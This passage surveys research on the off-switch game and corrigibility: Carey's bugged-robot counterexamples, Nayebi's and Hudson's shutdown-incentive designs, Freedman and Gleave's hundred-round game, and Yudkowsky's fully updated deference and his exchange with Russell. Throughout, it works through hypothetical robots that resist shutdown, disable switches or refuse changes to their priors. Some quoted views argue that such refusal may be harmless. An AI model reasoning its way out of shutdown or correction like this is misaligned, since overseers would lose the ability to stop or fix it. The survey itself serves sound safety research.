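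In Carey's counterexample, H repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one, but a programming error makes R represent both as the same action. Whenever R chooses that action, it performs the bad version. During the trial period, H always chooses the good version, and R's model appears to predict her perfectly. R passes the test and then performs the bad version indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, R will ignore every shutdown instruction. The test can't detect an error that affects R's predictions and its record of H's choices in the same way.

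### Why designers can't just add uncertainty

Some extra doubt would fix Carey's first game. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 1% probability to its formula having the wrong sign. Under its own formula, H should recommend the safe path only by mistake, at most 0.5% of the time, whereas she should recommend it whenever θ is 1 under the other formula. A recommendation of the safe path would therefore be strong evidence of a sign error. With a possible loss of 50, R would follow the recommendation, and would do so even if it had initially given a sign error a probability of only about 0.5%.

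But the designers would have to think of sign errors in advance. Carey argues that R would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, including its prior, its reward function and how it distinguishes between actions. Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so real designers will use approximations. Those approximations would have to be free of serious bugs and let R learn whatever turned out to be important in future situations.

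Making R less certain about everything has a different drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in a simulation. A designer builds a robot for an unknown customer, knowing only how preferences vary across customers. The robot then gets a noisy estimate of this customer's preferences. To make the robot more willing to defer, the designer can program it to treat the estimate as noisier than it is.

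Making the robot more uncertain increases its incentive to defer, but the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Uncertainty beyond that level reduces the value, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. H can veto a bad proposal, but a robot that has discounted her preferences can't learn from her veto which of eight actions it should have proposed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

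### A switch that depends on less

People most need a shutdown button when other safeguards have failed, and those failures may include errors in R's prior or reward function. Carey therefore argues that the button shouldn't depend on either being correct. He proposes a small, simple shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and whose code people could ideally verify rigorously. Even if much else about R is wrong, R should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it.

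One could reply that it is unfair to judge the uncertainty approach by a robot with a bug, since any safety method fails if people build it incorrectly. Carey accepts that some part of the system must work for any button to work, but he objects to how much must work under the uncertainty approach. A few hundred lines of code are easier to check than a prior over everything a person might want.

Carey's own games show that checking the module is not enough, because the hard-coded button worked as intended and the faulty robot bypassed it. Verifying the module's code can show that the module will override R when it receives an instruction, but whether R has an incentive to avoid the module depends on R's goals and options, which are the parts most likely to contain errors.

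Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe a system with such a module within the CIRL framework, and he doesn't conclude that assistance games are a dead end. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Carey was an assistant research fellow, similarly concludes only that a system that learns its utility function still needs additional lines of defence.

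Two designs from 2025 are meant to provide the missing incentive without relying on R's uncertainty about H's preferences. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* divides R's objective into five parts, in order of priority: deferring to H, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing to defer. Benavoli and colleagues also argue for giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

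In Nayebi's design, the robot would still ask despite a sign error in the task reward, as long as the reward stayed within the limit the designers used to set the weights. If the robot has to learn the design's five parts, or plans imperfectly, the guaranteed upper limit on its chance of failure rises in proportion to the errors. A large error in the part that rewards deference could still make the design fail.

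Deferring regardless of H's reliability can also leave her worse off. If she really does err 40% of the time about the hotel, this robot still asks, and she gets 7.6 instead of 10. Nayebi's guarantee that H will benefit on balance assumes that she switches the robot off whenever, given what she knows, she expects its action to be worse than shutdown. It also assumes that shutting down at the start is not harmful on average. Nayebi doesn't present the design as ready to apply to current language models.

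Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* starts from almost any goal, including a mistaken one, and changes how the agent is rewarded for pursuing it. The agent can reject shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. The designers estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent did reject. They immediately give the agent a reward equal to that estimate, whether or not it actually rejects, and add a small bonus for accepting.

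Suppose an action is worth 10 to the agent, and unplugging the off switch first would reduce that to 9. The estimate already assumes that the agent can refuse shutdown without losing anything, so unplugging the switch gains it nothing. The agent therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, and the bonus makes accepting shutdown slightly better than refusing it. The agent has no reason to protect its future rewards, because it has already received the action's full value as reward.

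Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to accept a legitimate shutdown signal but disable an illegitimate one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained with the alternatives almost never did. In the second, the agent had to accept a change of goal without taking extra steps to trigger it. The transformed agents came closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for accepting the change also worked well.

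The method requires that the agent's original goal not value avoiding changes for its own sake, and that interfering with the shutdown signal always do the agent some harm. If interfering were harmless, the transformed goal would give the agent no reason to avoid it. If it brought even a small benefit, as in Carey's game with the reusable button parts, the agent would prefer to interfere.

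## When the robot expects to learn without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even a calibrated robot may have a reason to disable its off switch if it can also learn what H wants from sources other than her decision.

In the hotel example, R believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to H, so letting a rational H decide has an expected value of 18. Suppose R could also judge the booking from records of her past trips. Relying on a source that is wrong with probability s has an expected value of 18 − 26s, because every error either loses a good booking or lets a bad one through. If H errs 5% of the time and the records are wrong 2% of the time, R expects 16.7 from letting her decide and about 17.5 from using the records.

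R could read the records with the switch still working. It gains by disabling the switch only if H might press it before R finishes reading, or might mistakenly stop a good booking afterwards. Being switched off early matters more in a longer game because R would also lose the future rounds.

### A hundred rounds

Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to many rounds. In their example, R has 100 rounds and two possible actions. Action A is worth −1 to H and action B is worth 1, but R doesn't know this. In each round R can act, propose an action, do nothing or shut itself down. H can tell R to shut down, but R decides whether to comply.

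In the first round, R proposes A and H tells it to shut down. R correctly concludes that A is not worth doing. If the game had only one round, R would shut down. With 99 rounds left, R does better to do nothing this round and propose B in the next, because B could earn up to 99 in total. Even if R thought B had only a 1% chance of being good, staying on to ask would be worth 0.99 on average, since H could veto B if it were bad.

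R does use H's judgement here, because it drops A. In the one-round game, using her judgement is the same as obeying her instruction. Over 100 rounds, R can do the first without the second, and the value of information gives it a reason to use her judgement but not to obey.

Freedman and Gleave fix the game by giving H a third reply, "wait", which means that R should drop the proposal but stay on. A rational H then orders a shutdown only if nothing R could do in the remaining rounds would be worth more than 0. R now learns about B as well as A from the order, and has no reason to refuse it.

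The repair requires H to judge everything R might do later. Suppose R starts out thinking B is equally likely to be good or bad, and that when H should say "wait", she mistakenly orders a shutdown one time in 100. After a shutdown order, R still thinks B has about a 1% chance of being good. If R can trust her verdict on B itself, staying on to ask her is worth about 0.98, so R stays on.

Freedman and Gleave also let R propose whole plans that specify what it will do after each possible reply, and they expect H to make mistakes more often as these plans get longer and more complicated. If designers built R to assume that H makes no mistakes, it would keep deferring to her, but it would also conclude that she wanted any subtle flaw in a plan she had approved.

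Alternatively, H could approve only plans that ask her about one small action at a time. She can easily check that a plan does this and can judge small actions accurately. But the number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Since answering takes time and effort, R sometimes does better to act without asking, although it would still shut down if H told it to.

The disobedient robots in these games mostly pause, wait or ask about something else, and are unlikely to carry out the proposal H rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and call for research on how much protection the weaker kinds give. In a newsletter summary of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah similarly says it is "not obviously bad" for a robot to disable its switch and then do nothing until it understands why H wanted it off. Shah expects really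 bad outcomes only if misspecification makes the robot confident in the wrong reward.

### Fully updated deference

In the Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI considers what the robot does once it has finished learning. His example begins with a robot that gives equal probability to three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The robot believes that humans know which function is right, in the sense that, left to themselves, they would achieve a fairly good outcome as measured by that function.

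The robot starts pursuing U₁ and sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It infers that U₁ is wrong and now gives U₂ and U₃ a 50% chance each. It could pursue one of them, or aim for the outcome c that does best on average, or shut down. After a shutdown, humans would bring about v₂ if U₂ is right and v₃ if U₃ is right. Shutdown beats the compromise when

½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃) > ½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c)

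This can hold even if humans are much less capable than the robot, because they pursue the right goal while the robot has to hedge. Their advantage grows with the number and variety of goals the robot considers possible, but it can also disappear. For example, if the robot considers only two goals, U₂, which counts paperclips, and U₃, which counts staples, then filling half the universe with each is better than anything people would plausibly do.

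Yudkowsky then adds another option. The robot could avoid being shut down, gather more evidence, and pursue whichever goal the evidence supports.

Suppose two goals are equally likely. A compromise is worth 4, and humans left to themselves achieve 6. The robot achieves 10 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues the wrong one. Let q be the probability that it will identify the right goal after learning.

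| The robot's option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Compromise now | 4 |
| Guess a goal now | 5 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to humans | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then act | 10q |

Shutdown beats both actions the robot could take immediately. But learning first beats shutdown if q, the robot's expected chance of identifying the right goal, is above 0.6, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. A robot with q = 0.9 values learning first at 9.

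The robot needs even less evidence if it can still shut down later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the evidence will settle the question and an 80% chance that it will reveal nothing. If the robot had to guess whenever the evidence revealed nothing, q would be exactly 0.6, and learning would have the same expected value as shutting down now. If it can shut down in those cases instead, the expected value of learning rises to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. If waiting doesn't lower the payoffs, any chance of raising its confidence above 60% gives the robot a reason to stay on for now.

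Once the robot has learned all it can, its remaining uncertainty no longer affects what it does. A forum post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, therefore suggests that people who rely on uncertainty for safety should think about how much the robot still expects to learn. One measure is the expected divergence between its belief now, P(t), and its belief m steps later:

E[KL(P(t + m) ‖ P(t))]

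KL divergence is a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. The expected divergence can be zero no matter how uncertain the robot is, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot learns.

The robot can resist before it finishes learning. In the worked example, it compares 9 with 6 at the start, when it still considers both goals equally likely. Its initial uncertainty therefore doesn't guarantee a period in which people can safely correct it. Yudkowsky thinks a machine that reasons as well as a capable human could foresee this, and perhaps a less capable one could too.

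### Unlearnable goals and changes to the prior

Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot believe that it can never find out which goal is right. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove its reason to defer. The robot defers because it believes that people would act well, and differently depending on which goal is right. If they do, it can learn the goal by watching them.

Suppose instead that people would do the same thing under either goal, and that this would be worth 6 in both cases. The robot would learn nothing from watching them. But an outcome worth 6 under both goals would then be possible, and a sufficiently capable robot could bring it about itself. The compromise would be worth at least 6 instead of 4, so shutdown would lose its advantage. If the robot's uncertainty has no connection with human behaviour, the robot has no reason to defer to humans.

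The same difficulty arises when people want to change the robot's prior. Suppose the designers realise that they left out a third goal, the one people actually have. The robot evaluates the change using its existing prior, which gives that goal no probability. By that standard, the change would only distract it from the two goals it considers possible, so it has a reason to resist. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly notes that the off-switch result applies more surely to shutdown than to attempts to redefine the objective.

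Yudkowsky suggests that a solution might require the robot to believe that its own reasoning about its goal will go wrong, even after it has taken people's objections into account. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Similarly, the robot would have to expect every conclusion about its goal to be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Yudkowsky offers this as a direction for research and doesn't claim to know a decision theory that would make it work.

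### If the robot has learned correctly

Defenders of the uncertainty approach question whether the robot's refusal would be bad for people. Suppose people do have one of the two goals in the example, and the robot would identify it correctly 90% of the time. People then get 9 on average if the robot refuses to shut down and 6 if it obeys. The refusal harms them only if the robot is wrong about the possible goals or about its ability to tell those goals apart. On this view, the fault is misspecification or poor calibration, and fully updated deference is not a separate problem.

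Shah argues that by the time a robot with correct beliefs had nothing left to learn, it would know that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed. In the discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, Shah describes such a robot as "aligned but not corrigible". Hadfield-Menell made a similar point in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021), saying that designers arguably wouldn't need an off switch if they had set up the inference correctly and it had truly removed the uncertainty.

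A robot with a long future would also have good reason to learn carefully. If it expected to act for a billion years, spending the first thousand on learning would take a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the extra learning had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed.

Hadfield-Menell pointed out in the same interview that people's preferences may also change, so the robot might never finish learning them. This gives it a lasting reason to observe people, but not necessarily to obey them. A stronger reason to obey is that people may know facts the robot doesn't. Clark adds that a robot certain of its goal may value oversight because it expects people to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal, although this benefit declines as the robot becomes more competent.

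People may also care about obedience itself. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible signal of what people want, and that an agent that wants to respect their preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to defying it. In the worked example, if defiance reduces people's utility by d, learning first is worth 10q − d. If d is greater than 4, even a robot certain to identify the right goal would shut down. But this protection also depends on the specification, because the robot must know how much people mind being defied.

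Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is desirable. He would prefer an assistant that asked for approval only when it was uncertain to one that asked before every minor action, provided its uncertainty was calibrated. He acknowledges that poor calibration would be dangerous. A robot convinced that you love vanilla ice cream might hear you ask for chocolate and conclude that you are biased against admitting your real tastes. He thinks a practical system needs both the usefulness that assistance games aim for and some protection against a faulty model, and that no good theory yet combines them.

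Hadfield-Menell told Filan that how a robot should defer depends on how well its designers have identified what matters for the task. If they have done this well, as they perhaps could for a self-driving car, the robot can work out for itself when to defer. Otherwise, it should simply obey for a long initial period.

If H gives an order that seems irrational, she may have made a mistake, or she may care about something missing from the robot's model. Hadfield-Menell said that observation alone can't always show which is true. For example, a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what a person does next could be part of a plan to get ice cream or the trigger for a tic she dislikes. To interpret the pattern, the robot needs assumptions about how behaviour relates to values, and its designers may get those assumptions wrong.

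### Russell's exchange with Yudkowsky

Scott Alexander set out the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. He imagines a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The robot is unsure only of the colour, so people try to persuade it that shutting down would serve its goal better than guessing. Instead, it asks them their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

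Russell objected that this robot must have started with a prior that ruled out everything except paperclips in three colours. A properly designed robot would start with a weak prior and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. According to Shah, *Human Compatible* proposes that the robot never give any hypothesis zero probability, and that it consider more complicated hypotheses when simple ones explain the evidence poorly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may require too much computation.

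Russell also applied the off-switch game to Yudkowsky's additional option. If the robot proposes to do nothing and keep observing, it should let H decide whether to allow that, unless it already knows what she will say. Russell sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, but otherwise the robot has a reason to let H stop it, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line.

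This reply works if H can correctly judge the consequences of leaving the robot on, including what it will do after learning. Pressing the switch would then show the robot that shutdown was better. But a robot that expected to achieve 9 might think she pressed it out of excessive caution. The robot's later action might also be harmful even if its observing was harmless. Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop observing once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and will protect itself beforehand because it foresees this.

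Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how large the robot's errors would be. Russell considered a prior that leaves out people's true utility function but includes one close enough that pursuing it would still give people at least 99.9% of the best achievable result. He thought this would probably be far better than anything they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky expected any learning rule people currently know how to state to produce a utility function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. The exchange contains no estimate of the error a real learning rule would produce.

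Russell rejected the charge that learning people's values only replaces the problem of specifying those values with the problem of specifying how to learn them. He said that writing an algorithm for square roots is real progress over trying to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But even a perfect rule would only remove the need to switch the robot off. People still couldn't do it, and if the designers had left out a line of code, the robot wouldn't let them add it.

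### Whether the switch must work when the robot is wrong

Critics of the uncertainty approach wanted corrigibility so that people could switch the robot off and try again if they had specified value learning incorrectly. Uncertainty doesn't provide this safeguard, because the robot's willingness to shut down depends on the same specification. Defenders of the approach can accept that and still argue that a good enough specification would make the robot's disobedience harmless. The dispute is therefore about whether the switch must work even when the robot's account of human values is wrong, as Carey's last-resort switch is meant to.

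In the worked example, whether people gain from the robot's refusal to shut down depends on the probability and size of its error. Let m be the probability that neither of the robot's two goals is right, in which case pursuing either would be worth −100 to people. The robot's prior leaves this possibility out, so the robot still compares 9 with 6 and refuses to shut down. For people, the refusal is worth 9(1 − m) − 100m, while shutdown is worth 6. They gain from the refusal if m is below about 2.8%. Above that, they would be better off with a switch that worked whatever the robot believed.

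The uncertainty approach might still be useful for a time. If research on human decision-making advanced as quickly as robots' capabilities, designers might always have a model of what people want that is good enough for the robots then in use.

Designers who think the risk of error is too high could reward the robot directly for keeping the switch usable, as in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. In that design, the switch counts as usable only if the robot would end up off after waiting for H and receiving her order to shut down. The robot would still have this incentive even if it could learn about H's preferences another way.

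According to Clark, the original off-switch result requires calibrated uncertainty, sufficiently rational human interventions and no other source of the same information. Clark conjectures that trained systems usually don't meet these conditions, because current methods optimise behaviour against a fixed reward and don't represent the objective as unknown. A system can know that people gave it its goal and still be certain what the goal is. When Alexander made a similar point, Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that existing inference methods could not track the kind of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need, and that building current systems as assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk.
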